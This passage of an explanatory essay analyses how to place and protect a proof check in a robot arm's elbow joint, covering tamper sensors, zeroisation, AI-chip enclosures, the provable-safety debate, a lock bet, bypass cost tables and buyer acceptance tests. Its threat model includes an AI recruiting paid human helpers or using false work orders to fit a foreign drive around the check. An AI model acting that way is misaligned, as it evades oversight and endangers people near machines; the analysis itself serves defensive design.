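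A tamper report covers only what the sensors can detect. If the owner leaves the original driver switched on but runs the motor from another one, the original can still correctly report that nobody has opened it. Comparing that report with other data may reveal the bypass, much as the smart tachograph compares motion data from the gearbox with satellite positions. For example, the joint's angle sensor might register movement while the original driver supplies no current. The owner could disconnect that sensor too, but the manufacturer might then become suspicious of a robot that is switched on all week without registering any movement.

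Somebody also has to act on the alarm. If the manufacturer only emails the owner, hourly reporting is no better than a warning light.

### What zeroisation stops

Zeroisation does not have to wait for anyone. A battery-powered circuit can erase the keys before the intruder reaches the memory that holds them.

If somebody opens the housing of the elbow's driver, the driver loses its key and can no longer verify new envelopes, so it cuts torque and the arm coasts to a stop. The firmware must refuse every command when the key is missing. If the driver has a service mode that lets it run without a key until a technician pairs it again, opening the housing would switch the check off.

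An ordinary motor does not need the key, so it will still turn if another drive feeds its wires. Zeroisation, which erases the key, therefore does not change the lowest of the invented bypass figures, 6 for a foreign drive. It would help much more if a locked power stage were inside the motor's housing, because an intruder trying to reach the windings would trigger the erasure.

Zeroisation also creates a new way to disable a machine. Tegmark and Omohundro raised the possibility that an attacker might blow fuses on purpose, and erasing keys can have the same effect. A dismissed employee with a screwdriver could stop a row of robots in minutes without understanding their software. Sensors that react to more conditions, such as heat, vibration or a change in voltage, can be set off in more ways.

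Accidents can also set off tamper sensors. A factory with 20 seven-jointed arms has 140 drivers. If each gives a false alarm once in 50 years, the factory has nearly three a year. At the earlier figure of 480 dollars in lost work per repair, these false alarms cost about 1,340 dollars a year, not counting parts or a technician. This gives the owner another reason to buy a bypass.

A milder response is to lock the driver until an authorised person has inspected it. This makes false alarms less disruptive and gives saboteurs less to gain. However, an attacker can bribe or deceive whoever unlocks the driver, as with pairing.

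### Enclosures for AI chips

The most developed recent work on secure enclosures concerns the chips that train and run AI models. Governments that agreed to limit AI development would need to verify how the others were using their chips. Petrie and Aarne propose placing a trustworthy processor beside each chip to monitor its use, and putting both inside a secure enclosure.

A tamper-evident enclosure, which is probably the simpler kind to build, is enough if inspectors only need to know what a chip has done. If the chip must be unable to break a rule in future, the enclosure has to disable the chip before an intruder can remove the monitoring. A proof check restricts a robot's future motion, so by the same reasoning the robot needs the second, more difficult kind of enclosure.

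Petrie and Aarne consider several ways to disable a chip permanently, including a voltage surge and tiny fuses throughout its circuits. They also want chips to send frequent "all OK" signals, so that inspectors can investigate those that stop. They argue that even seals an expert can defeat would help, because it would be difficult to defeat them on a large share of the chips in a data centre without anyone noticing.

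Heat and repairs complicate the enclosure's design. Some chips give off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure to cool them. A larger enclosure is easier to build but contains more parts that may fail, and for security nobody should reopen it to repair them. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so the system can survive a few failures. They think state attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and that the cost of doing so for each device is hard to estimate.

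*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies on seals even less. Cankaya expects that nobody will soon be able to guarantee detecting all tampering by a highly capable adversary, and that doing so may be impossible. The design therefore adds cameras, sensors or guards, and inspections of random samples.

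The main advantage of inspection is that the adversary wants to stay hidden. A government that cheats in secret has to escape detection at every inspection. Cheating is not worthwhile if the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. Suppose a robot's owner would gain 1,800 dollars a year from a bypass, as in the earlier example of mistaken refusals, and each inspection has a 0.5 probability of detecting it. With one inspection a year, the penalty would have to exceed 3,600 dollars. With monthly inspections, detection within the year would be almost certain if the inspections were independent, and a penalty just above 1,800 dollars would be enough.

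Cankaya also warns that an alarm does not reveal its cause. If a cheater can blame a malfunction, the deterrent weakens, but treating every fault as cheating would wreck the agreement. A robot's owner could likewise blame a torn seal on a collision, perhaps correctly.

### Why a factory robot is harder to protect

A workshop may have none of the guards, cameras and entry records that data centres already have, and its owner may be the adversary. Cankaya worries that an attacker could practise in secret on a copy of the system, and someone attacking a robot can usually buy a second one to practise on.

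Unlike an AI chip, which stays in its rack, a robot arm accelerates, vibrates, flexes its cables and sometimes hits things. Normal operation may therefore set off tamper sensors that are sensitive enough to detect a careful intruder. Technicians also have good reasons to open a robot, and each authorised visit is an opportunity to alter it.

The biggest difference is what the enclosure contains. The AI chip is scarce and the adversary wants to use it, so disabling it defeats the purpose of breaking in. In a robot, the enclosure protects the motor driver, but the adversary wants the motor. An agreement between states can also tolerate a few altered chips among many thousands, whereas one altered robot arm can injure somebody.

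A robot's driver is easier to enclose than an AI chip because it gives off far less heat and could sit in a closed metal box. But the budget for the box is smaller. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would typically accept at most about 1% to 2% in extra cost. That is 300 to 600 dollars for a 30,000-dollar chip, but only 5 to 11 dollars for one of AGILOped's 545-dollar actuators, which would pay for a seal and a switch but probably not for a sensing mesh with its own battery.

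## Whether resistance to physical bypass can be proved

Engineers usually test seals and sensors by attacking them, which can reveal weaknesses but can't prove there are none. A mathematical proof would cover every attack of a given kind, including those nobody has thought of. Some advocates of proof checks want such proofs for the hardware itself, so motor drivers may one day be sold as "provably secure". The value of that claim depends on what the proof assumes.

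### The case for proof

Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs that a device detects every physically possible attack, which they list as a challenge for future research. Engineers would need a formal model of the device, a description of what an adversary can do, and a precise rule for when the device must raise an alarm or erase its keys. They would also have to approximate physical objects such as locks and motors as computations and bound the error.

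Tegmark and Omohundro think humanity needs such proofs to control powerful AI. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every situation fitting a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there is a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may well find.

The theorem supports only the weaker conclusion that, if there is no proof, the property fails in some situation that fits the axioms, which may not be the real one. Suppose a formal description of the elbow doesn't specify whether a second drive is connected to the motor. Nobody can then prove that the motor moves only after the check accepts a command, because the description also fits robots with a second drive. Adding an axiom that rules out a second drive makes the proof possible, but the result then doesn't apply to a robot whose owner has connected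 one, which can be done in a weekend.

In the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), Omohundro accepts that any formal security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers. For the most critical infrastructure, that class would include every agent that obeys the laws of physics. A narrower class makes the proof easier. If attackers can only send messages to the robot, a proof about its software is enough, but if they can open the housing, the proof also needs a model of the physical device.

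Omohundro also warns that an adversary may attack at a level below the one modelled. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, an effect the chip's digital design does not allow for. A proof about a check on the robot's planning computer would not cover this attack if the proof assumed that memory keeps its contents. Omohundro proposes modelling the lower levels too, including the electromagnetic behaviour of the memory chip.

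### The objections

Andrew Dickson, one of the critics quoted in Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), argues that proofs are about simplified and uncertain representations of the world, not the world itself. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers obtained a guarantee that the onboard software was free of certain design errors. The guarantee did not cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. A robot's owner can cause such a fault deliberately.

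Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Its wiring may differ from the diagram, or it may contain a backdoor.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library used by about a million developers, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even with a proof relative to a world model, somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

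In the discussion under *Provably Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds adds that safety is a property of a whole system, including its social and technical surroundings. Even if a proof about the elbow's motor driver is flawless, someone could still use a false work order to get the driver replaced.

### The reply and its limits

Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, agrees that every model is imperfect but replies that a guarantee needs an accurate model, not an exact one. For example, a model used only to predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be accurate even if no one knows the exact temperature. Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything the real system might do, and perhaps more.

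The elbow's torque shows how this works. The motor's torque constant is nominally 0.1 newton-metres per ampere, and 90% of the torque gets through the gears. Suppose that engineers are sure only that the constant is at most 0.11 and that the gears do not add torque. With a 10:1 gear ratio and a limit of 10 amperes, they can still prove that the driver produces no more than

10 × 1 × 0.11 × 10 = 11 newton-metres

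at the joint. The usual figure is 9, so the bound is loose but true.

The torque limit no longer holds if an owner fits a motor with a constant of 0.2, which could produce 20 newton-metres from the same current. The engineers could allow for such motors by lowering the current limit to 5.5 amperes, but the original motor would then produce only about 5 newton-metres and the robot would lose nearly half its strength. A foreign drive is worse, because the original driver's current limit doesn't apply to it. A model that allows for a foreign drive is still sound, but it gives no useful torque limit unless the motor itself depends on the check. Overapproximation therefore works much better when engineers are uncertain about a part than when someone replaces it.

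Dickson asks which machine a proof describes. Ammann answers that cryptographic authentication can tie a proof to a particular system, using secure hardware of the kind Petrie and Aarne propose for AI chips, but grants that this works only if nobody has tampered with the hardware. That is a reasonable answer for a machine in a guarded building, but it is circular when the proof is supposed to show that a robot resists tampering, because the link between proof and robot depends on that resistance.

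The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Ammann does not promise complete safety, and considers the approach less suitable where the outcome depends on what individual people do. A single technician answering a phone call is such a case. Dickson accepts that AI will probably help find proofs, and would find the claims much more reasonable if they were about rough failure rates. Hatfield-Dodds supports the research as part of a wider portfolio and broadly favours using AI to write verified software.

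Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds still disagree about whether anyone can produce useful guarantees for complicated physical systems. Ammann would add a monitor that switches to a cautious backup controller when observations depart from the model. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's reply, calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This goes too far, since a guarantee that rests on assumptions is more useful if something detects when those assumptions fail. But the monitor must be placed where it can detect the failure, and one inside the elbow's original driver cannot stop a motor that another drive is running.

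### The lock bet

In 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed 14 projects, including a provably unpickable mechanical lock. Researchers would simulate locks and ways of picking them, then verify human designs or have an AI create provably unpickable ones. Omohundro suggested physically separating the part of the lock that senses the key's shape from the part that checks it, so that an intruder couldn't learn the right shape from any part they could reach.

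Hatfield-Dodds called the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that nobody would attempt it, or that the attempt would fail in design, in manufacture or when a lock picker tried to open it. Omohundro declined, explaining that he was saying the projects should happen, not predicting that they would. Ben Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

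The bet has two stages:

| Date | Hatfield-Dodds wins if | Goldhaber wins if |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | There is no formally verified design, or the proof does not rule out mechanical picking, or fewer than three consistent copies exist | Not yet possible |
| End of 2027 | An expert has picked the lock | Experts have made credible attempts and failed |

The lock's design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the people trying to pick the lock must be able to study it beforehand. Goldhaber asked why one working prototype would not be enough. Hatfield-Dodds replied that a lock someone can make only once has little practical use, and that a single copy might be damaged during the test. If it is unclear whether anyone produced the lock, or if nobody makes a credible attempt to pick it, each side of the bet gives half its stake to charity. The team behind the forum LessWrong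 settles disputes.

Ignoring the charity outcome, Goldhaber breaks even at a probability p of winning where

10,000 p = 1,000 (1 − p)

which gives p = 1/11, or about 9%. Goldhaber later put the probability below 10%, because no relevant project joining software to physical devices had started in the previous six months, but did not concede.

By early December 2026, nobody seems to have announced a verified lock, and there is no sign that either side has paid. If no verified lock appears by the end of the month, Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet.

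The nearest attempts at proving resistance to physical bypass had no formal proof. Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026) describes a lock whose maker sent copies to lock pickers. A hobbyist opened one in a little over an hour, and a part that the maker had added to prevent that kind of attack made little difference. Another "unpickable" lock, from 2020, also failed and had several weaknesses that were easier to exploit. Both makers had tried to anticipate attacks, and a proof's model of the attacker would have to anticipate all of them.

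### Why there is no verified lock

The advocates were right to expect rapid progress in theorem proving. In 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level within about two years. Ammann noted in 2025 that AI's success rate on miniF2F, a set of competition problems for computer-checked proofs, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. In November 2025, Hubert and colleagues' *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* presented AlphaProof, an AI system that proves olympiad problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

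Tegmark and Omohundro described formal verification as a search problem in which the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. There are about 1.1 trillion candidates for a proof of 40 binary symbols, but only about 2.1 million if an AI can split the task into two proofs of 20 symbols each. AI has become very good at this kind of search, but somebody must first write down what to prove.

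To prove that a lock can't be picked, engineers would have to describe the shape and wear of every moving part, how much copies of the lock differ, and every tool that fits through the keyhole. They would also have to define "picking". Commenters on the bet asked whether an unusual machine that opened the lock without damaging it would count, and one argued that finding an adequate definition was a large part of the problem. For the elbow, engineers would have to describe the housing, the connectors and every way of sending current through the windings.

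*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan for a research programme at the British government funding agency ARIA, gives some support to the view that modelling has become the bottleneck. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. ARIA moved 18 million pounds from fine-tuning AI models to modelling and verification tools, partly because AI was improving faster than it had expected.

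The missing lock is weak evidence for this view, because there are simpler explanations. Perhaps nobody tried. Goldhaber lowered the estimate because projects had not started, and a stake of 10,000 dollars would not pay an engineer for long. Researchers also had more urgent work. ARIA's programme starts with cybersecurity, where AI is making attacks easier, and leaves most physical systems for later. Strong theorem provers were still new, which left little time to design a lock and manufacture three copies. Every practical mechanical lock may also be pickable, in which case better models and provers would not help.

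An actual attempt would be much more informative. If a team completed a model but could not find a proof, either the proof search would be the obstacle or the design would be flawed. If the team found a proof and someone then picked the lock using a method the model did not cover, Dickson's objection would look much stronger. Modelling seems more likely than proof search to be the technical bottleneck, now that AI is so good at finding proofs, but the bet cannot confirm this without a lock.

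Even a lock that won the bet for Goldhaber would prove little about whether a robot arm's proof check can be bypassed. Picking a lock corresponds to disabling the check itself, at a cost of D_k in the cheapest-bypass rule. A burglar can also leave the lock alone and cut the hasp or remove the door. One Hackaday reader describes an office whose electronic locks have exposed wires to the door release. Another reader objects that this is a failure of implementation, not design. That is a fair defense of the design, but the office is still insecure, and the wires to the elbow's motor are exposed in the same way.

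### Who could make each assumption false

Anyone who reads that a robot is provably secure should list the proof's assumptions and ask who could make each one false with a screwdriver, a purchase or a phone call. Suppose that a manufacturer has proved that the elbow will never exceed its torque limit without a valid envelope while a person is within reach. The list might begin like this:

| Assumption | Who could make it false | With what |
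|---|---|---|
| The driver runs the verified program | An outsider who deceives the manufacturer's staff | A phone call that gets them to sign a different program |
| Only the checker and the driver hold the key | A technician with a pairing tool | A phone call that sends the technician to pair another device |
| The motor has the stated torque constant | The owner | The purchase of a stronger motor |
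| No other drive feeds the motor | The owner or a technician | A purchase and a screwdriver |
| The sensor that detects people faces the bench | Anyone in the workshop | A screwdriver |

Published proofs often state the physical assumptions they depend on. The proof for the APEX architecture, for example, does not cover physical attacks on the chip. A sales brochure may leave these assumptions out, but a reader can fill them in by tracing the actuation chain from the check to the motor and adding an assumption for each connection not already covered.

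The answers matter only for the adversaries the reader is worried about. The fourth assumption may hold against a remote attacker with no helper on site, but not against an owner who wants the arm to move faster.

A seller should be able to supply the list and name the class of attackers. If the seller can do neither, the buyer should assume that the proof covers only the software.

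## Comparing the four placements on one robot joint

Once a buyer knows which assumptions could fail, the next step is to estimate how hard each one would be to break. For the elbow, that means drawing the chain, marking every point where somebody could command or power the motor, and estimating the equipment, hours and skills each adversary would need there, along with their chance of success. In this example, an ordinary cable connects the motor to a separate driver box. An adversary succeeds if the joint does its normal work without an accepted certificate. Equipment has list prices, but the other estimates are assumptions, and anyone assessing a different robot should replace them.

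### The chain and its entry points

planning computer —1→ controller —2→ motor driver —3→ power stage —4→ motor —5→ forearm

Someone can connect other equipment at each numbered link. A laptop can send targets at link 1, and another controller can send torque commands at link 2. Other equipment can supply switching signals at link 3 and motor current at link 4. Link 5 is mechanical, and connecting other equipment there means replacing the whole joint.

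The drawing should include inputs that the robot doesn't use. For example, ODrive sells a drive that suits the elbow's 48 V supply and accepts commands over USB, a serial line or a CAN bus, or as step pulses, pulse widths or an analog voltage. If the elbow's driver accepted the same inputs, a check that examined only CAN messages would miss commands sent through the other five. The drawing should also show the check's update route, its key and the sensor that detects people, because an adversary can use these to disable or mislead the check.

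ODrive sells the drive for $229. SparkFun's *Teensy 4.1*, a 600 MHz controller board with three CAN ports, costs $31.50. A complete 48 V joint with motor, gears, driver and angle sensor costs $729, according to Leadshine's *HJ2-80F101D24-NK-EC 80mm Harmonic Integrated Actuator, EtherCAT Communication Robot Joint Module*. The joint is rated for 30 newton-metres of torque, more than three times what the elbow needs. The median wage for robotics technicians in the United States is $35.53 an hour, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 17-3024.01*.

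| Link | Equipment | Parts | Owner's hours (assumed) | Owner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A laptop the owner already has | $0 | 1 | $36 |
| 2 | Controller board | $31.50 | 8 | $316 |
| 3 | Controller board | $31.50 | 24 | $884 |
| 4 | Motor drive | $229 | 4 | $371 |
| 5 | Complete joint | $729 | 3 | $836 |

If the check is in the planning software, disabling the check itself takes the owner an assumed two hours, at a cost of $71. Disabling it in any of the other three placements costs more than $1,000.

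### Pricing the adversaries

A technician needs the same parts as the owner and is assumed to need half the time. A remote attacker buys no parts but pays for software expertise, at an assumed $100 an hour. The work takes 10 hours if the check is in the planning software, 100 if it is in the controller firmware and 500 if it is in either of the two lower placements. In those two, a separate upstream checker sends the expiring envelopes of the split design, and subverting that checker also takes 500 hours.

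An AI directing people has to find a helper first. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentions offers on RentAHuman ranging from $30 an hour for counting pigeons to $100 for playing exhibition badminton. Assume that the AI pays $100 an hour for the work and spends $50 on each person it approaches. If s is the chance that a person agrees and d the chance that they report the request, the AI succeeds before anyone reports it with probability

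s / (s + d)

and approaches 1/(s + d) people on average. For a technician, let s be 10% and d 5%. The AI then succeeds two times in three, after about seven approaches that cost $333 in all. Plugging in a cable looks more innocent, so let s be 30% and d 2% for that job. The AI then succeeds 94% of the time and spends $156 on approaches.

The table applies the cheapest-bypass rule to these figures. Its skill levels come from ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), a European method for scoring physical attacks. A layman has no particular expertise, a proficient person knows how the product's security behaves, and an expert has professional experience.

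| Check stands in | Remote attacker | Owner | Technician | AI directing people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning software | $1,000; 10 hours; proficient; network log, if kept | $36; 1 hour; proficient; hardly any trace | $18; 30 minutes; proficient; hardly any trace | $206; a week; layman as helper; messages |
| Controller firmware | $10,000; 100 hours; expert; perhaps a log entry | $316; 8 hours; proficient; extra board | $174; 4 hours; proficient; extra board | $762; two weeks; proficient helper; foreign drive and messages |
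| Motor driver | $50,000; 500 hours; expert; perhaps a log entry | $371; 4 hours; proficient; foreign drive | $300; 2 hours; proficient; foreign drive | $762; two weeks; proficient helper; foreign drive and messages |
| Power stage | $50,000; 500 hours; expert; perhaps a log entry | $371; 4 hours; proficient; foreign drive | $300; 2 hours; proficient; foreign drive | $762; two weeks; proficient helper; foreign drive and messages |

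The top row applies to a controller that accepts unsigned targets. If the check signed its targets and the controller rejected all others, the entries in the top row would be close to those in the firmware row.

### What moving the check gains

Moving the check closer to the motor helps most against remote attackers. Their cost rises tenfold when the check moves from the planning software to the firmware, and fivefold when it moves from the firmware to the driver. Moving it from the driver to the power stage adds nothing to the cost because the attacker can subvert the upstream checker instead. If subverting that checker took 2,000 hours, a bypass would cost $200,000 with the check in the power stage and still $50,000 with it in the driver.

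But the remote figures apply only to an attacker who recruits nobody. A remote attacker willing to hire a technician has the same options as the AI and pays $762 rather than $50,000.

Moving the check from the firmware to the driver raises an owner's cost of bypassing it by only $55, because a foreign drive costs little more than a foreign controller once labor is included. Since programming the controller board takes longer than fitting the drive, the increase is about $200 for an owner who counts their own time as free and disappears for one who values it at more than about $49 an hour.

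The maximum cost of a bypass depends on the price of the drive. Teknic charges about $400 for an industrial drive bought in quantity, which would raise the owner's total to roughly $550. Pololu's *A89301-Based Sensorless Brushless Motor Controller, 50V, 11A* costs $21.95. It uses no angle sensor, so it would be poorly suited to precise work, but it can supply the elbow's 10 amperes. An adversary could therefore turn the joint, without precise control, for about $164, wherever the check was placed below the planning software.

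The gain is larger for a whole arm. One replacement controller could command all seven joints for perhaps $884, if programming it took 24 hours, while seven foreign drives would cost about $2,600.

Moving the check from the firmware to the driver makes a bypass more expensive for the technician but halves the time it takes, from four hours to two. A technician on a three-hour visit would fit the drive in either case, unless they had programmed a controller board at home beforehand. If the technician's pairing tool can authorise a new upstream checker without anyone else's approval, the cost of bypassing the driver check may fall to an hour's work, or $36, making the driver a weaker placement than the firmware.

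As expected, a bypass costs the AI as much as it costs the technician, plus the cost and risk of recruiting a helper. But money is a poor measure of the difficulty, because the employer may pay for both the drive and the labour if the AI uses a false work order. The AI's main obstacle is then the risk of exposure, which rises if the helper has to rewire the robot rather than plug in a cable.

### Adding detection and deciding

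Placement also affects what an inspector can find. A laptop connected to the controller for an hour leaves almost no trace, whereas a foreign drive stays on the motor cable. If a monthly inspection has a 10% chance of detecting a bypass of the planning software and a 50% chance of detecting a foreign drive, the formula for undetected time gives an average of 285 days for the software bypass and 45 days for the drive.

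An owner who gains $1,800 a year from a bypass, as in the example of mistaken refusals, would take 75 days to recover the $371 spent on a foreign drive. Monthly inspections would on average find the drive before then. But an owner who keeps the drive can refit it for $142 in labour and recover that in 29 days, so the manufacturer or insurer needs a penalty as well as inspections.

A technician has more to lose. If a bypass has a 10% chance of costing a technician half a year's pay, or about $37,000, the expected loss is around $3,700, twelve times the price of the bypass. Recording who opened the robot and when is likely to deter technicians more than any change in where the check is placed.

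For this elbow, the driver is the lowest placement worth paying for. A check there makes remote attacks much harder and protects the whole arm better than a firmware check does. Moving the check down to the power stage adds no protection against any of the four adversaries. If the owner is the only adversary of concern and a single joint can do the harm, a firmware check with its own processor is almost as good, and the money saved would be better spent on inspections that trace the whole motor cable.

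### Changing the assumptions

If the manufacturer seals the drive and motor together, an owner has to open the housing or replace the joint. Opening it might take 20 hours and a new drive, about $940 in all, so the cheapest bypass becomes the $729 joint, or $836 with labour. Sealing therefore more than doubles the owner's cost. It also allows less frequent inspection. With a 50% chance of detection each time, inspections every 50 days or so are enough to make the separate drive unprofitable, while every 113 days would do for the sealed joint. (Both figures assume that the owner loses the parts when caught.)

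That gain depends on which joint the owner accepts as a substitute. Leadshine's *All Integrated Actuator Products* lists a larger joint for $479, which would cut the total to $586. If the elbow needs a brake to hold its load with the power off, the unit in RobotShop's *High Dynamic Load Scenarios Harmonic Drive Reducer Robot Joint Motor Actuator* costs $1,780, raising the total to $1,887. Unusual mountings would help less than a designer might hope, because Leadshine offers custom flanges and sample code for connecting its joints to common controllers.

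A fleet of 10,000 identical robots changes the figures more. If somebody spends $200,000 on finding a way to disable the check in the driver and puts the method into a technician's kit, the research costs $20 per robot. If the kit takes half an hour to use, each bypass costs $38. Foreign drives also become cheaper in quantity, at $209 each, and with ready-made cables they might take only an hour to fit, for a total of $245 including labor. The kit therefore becomes the cheapest bypass once the research cost is spread over about 900 robots.

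One technician would need two and a half years of full-time work to use the kit on all 10,000 robots, so a kit is most dangerous when other technicians can copy it. Giving every robot its own key would remove the kit's advantage over a foreign drive if it raised the work to more than about six hours per robot.

A single security rating can hide this risk. In ENISA's method, evaluators score the work of discovering an attack separately from the work of repeating it, then add the two scores. For example, discovery might score 17 points because it takes an expert more than a month and requires sensitive design information, specialised equipment and three or four working samples. Repeating the attack might score 8 because a technician with the kit can do it in under an hour. The total of 25 puts the device in the "moderate" band, the second highest. But from the second robot onward, the adversary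 only has to repeat the attack, and a score of 8 by itself would fall below the lowest band, so a buyer should ask for both scores.

Remote attacks spread even more easily. If a flaw worth $50,000 worked on every robot in the fleet, the attack would cost $5 per robot. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a presentation from an industry body for secure chips, calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic" and gives remote attacks on connected devices much more weight than physical ones. For a large fleet, the manufacturer should therefore spend first on the upstream checker, its key and its update route.

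With yearly instead of monthly inspections, a foreign drive would go unnoticed for an average of 18 months rather than 45 days. The owner in the example would gain about $2,700 in that time, against a cost of $371. Machine safety uses both intervals. SHP, a British safety magazine, reports that the standard for guard interlocks requires a monthly test at the highest performance level and a yearly test at the next level down. A drive manual quoted in ManualsLib's *Proof test interval* recommends similar intervals for safety functions.

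Engineers chose these intervals to find random faults, not foreign drives. SEW-Eurodrive's *Maintaining the STO function* also calls for a test after any maintenance or change to the safety system, and the same rule would suit the elbow.

Competition from joints without a proof check matters most before anyone buys the robot. Leadshine's joint has overload protection and unspecified "safety control algorithms", but the company mentions no proof check. If a check adds $10 to the price of a joint, a customer can save $10 by buying one without it. Placement and seals can't prevent this, so customers need a reason to buy the checked version, such as a legal duty or an insurer's condition.

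Sealing would have no benefit after the purchase if an unchecked joint with the same bolts and plugs cost less than about $335 and took an hour to fit.

### Acceptance tests

A buyer can check much of this before paying. The tests should run on the assembled robot, with the arm clear of people, and the seller should state each expected result in advance.

Tests with malformed commands come first because they are easy to automate. The tester sends the check a stream of messages with missing fields, impossible values, old counters or random data. The check should refuse every one and keep working. Sending three million messages at 1,000 a second takes 50 minutes. If none gets through, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million similar messages would. This result is weak evidence about a message that an adversary has designed to exploit a particular flaw, so the buyer should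 also ask who reviewed the code that reads the messages.

*Sentinel*, a 2026 Manifund funding proposal by the systems architect Keith Gariepy, would make such tests reproducible. A small board between an untrusted controller and an actuator would limit each command and log the change. A public test suite would send the board malformed and random messages, count how often it locked up, and publish its typical and slowest response times. Gariepy reports a bench prototype that keeps position commands within a set range, but says it is not certified as a safety device.

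Sentinel is still a proposal, and it leaves tests of tampering and bypass to a later stage. The board would sit at link 2, so a foreign drive at link 4 would bypass it. By default, the board would reduce an excessive command to the permitted limit instead of stopping the arm, because Gariepy expects that needless stops would tempt people to bypass it. This works with the elbow's envelopes, because their certificates cover every motion within the limits. A certificate for one exact trajectory would not cover the reduced command.

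In *Proposal*, on a robotics forum, a respondent to Gariepy's idea wanted tests of commands that arrive by an unexpected route, since most of the real failures they see are "a second door, not a weak door". They also asked what happens when each component fails, and whether limits that hold at 10 commands a second still hold at 200. The elbow's driver needs that rate test at 1,000 commands a second, with the other joints moving.

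Finally, the respondent asked for the same measurements without any stress on the system. For a proof check, that run would measure how often the check refuses good commands. At 288,000 commands a shift, confirming a rate below one in a million would take about ten shifts without a mistaken refusal.

To test how the arm responds to disconnected parts, the tester unplugs the upstream checker, each sensor and each data cable in turn while the arm moves slowly. With the 25-millisecond envelopes and a drive that takes up to 30 milliseconds to cut torque, the arm should begin to coast within 55 milliseconds of the checker being unplugged. If the motor is still driving the arm after that, it will also keep driving it when someone removes the check on purpose.

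A buyer can check whether pairing works by swapping parts. Dearden's *How to prevent operator bypass* distinguishes guard switches that accept any compatible actuator from those that accept only the one assigned to them. With the first type, a spare actuator can hold the switch closed while the guard is open. Dearden runs the British arm of a company that sells such switches, but a buyer can easily test the distinction. If the elbow's driver or upstream checker is replaced with one from another robot of the same model, the elbow should not move until somebody authorises the exchange. If the seller claims that the motor depends on the check, the buyer should also have an independent engineer try running the motor with a standard drive.

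Dearden also recommends a start-up test in which operators open and close every guard at the beginning of each shift, so that anyone who has bypassed a guard must undo the bypass each time. In a similar test for the elbow, the original driver could move the joint slightly and compare its current with the angle sensor's reading. An owner using a foreign drive would have to reconnect the original driver first. Changing over twice a shift, at 15 minutes each time, would take 125 hours over 250 shifts and cost $4,400, far more than the owner gains from the bypass. The owner could avoid most of that cost by automating the changeover or never starting the original driver, so someone outside the workshop has to notice when a test result is missing.

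A self-test can also fail on its own. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026), a preprint that specifies an independent monitor for robots, warns that if a monitor sets its reference values while the machine is still settling, it can silently disable a check and leave a normal-looking record. The elbow's self-test should therefore include the same harmless, uncertified command that a second person would send after a repair.

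Each of the preprint's eleven requirements comes with a procedure that a third party can carry out, but the preprint offers no empirical validation. A buyer of the elbow should likewise ask for evidence that a third party can check: the test program, the robot's settings, the firmware version, the full logs and the number of trials, including failures. An engineer not paid by the seller should then repeat the tests on a robot the buyer has chosen from stock.

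This may eventually become easier, because the final draft of the new edition of ISO's interlock standard adds test procedures for guards. Many of the products for AI-controlled machines are still plans. Robotics 24/7's *Wilder X unveils a proposed machine-side governance boundary for physical AI* describes a device that would withdraw a robot's permission to move when evidence is missing or out of date. Wilder X says its engineering records do not prove that it has a finished prototype or a validated safety function.

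### Signs of a poor design

The name of a safety function can mislead a buyer. maxon's data sheet for one small motor controller lists safe torque off as "yes (not certified)", while maxon's 2026/27 catalogue rates the function on another model at SIL 3. Both controllers have the feature, but only the second comes with a stated limit on dangerous failures. Other warning signs are easier to spot:

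- The seller knows the length of the encryption key but not the price of a drive that would run the motor without it.
- The controller accepts unsigned targets, or the driver has a working input that the check does not cover.
- The arm keeps moving after someone unplugs the checker.
- All robots of one model share a key.
- One technician can authorise a replacement checker or driver alone.
- The service mode allows full speed beside a person.
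- The manufacturer sells the same joint without the check, with the same bolts and plugs.
- The seal has a serial number that nobody outside the workshop has recorded.
- The seller has a video of the check stopping the arm but no count of how often it refused a good command.
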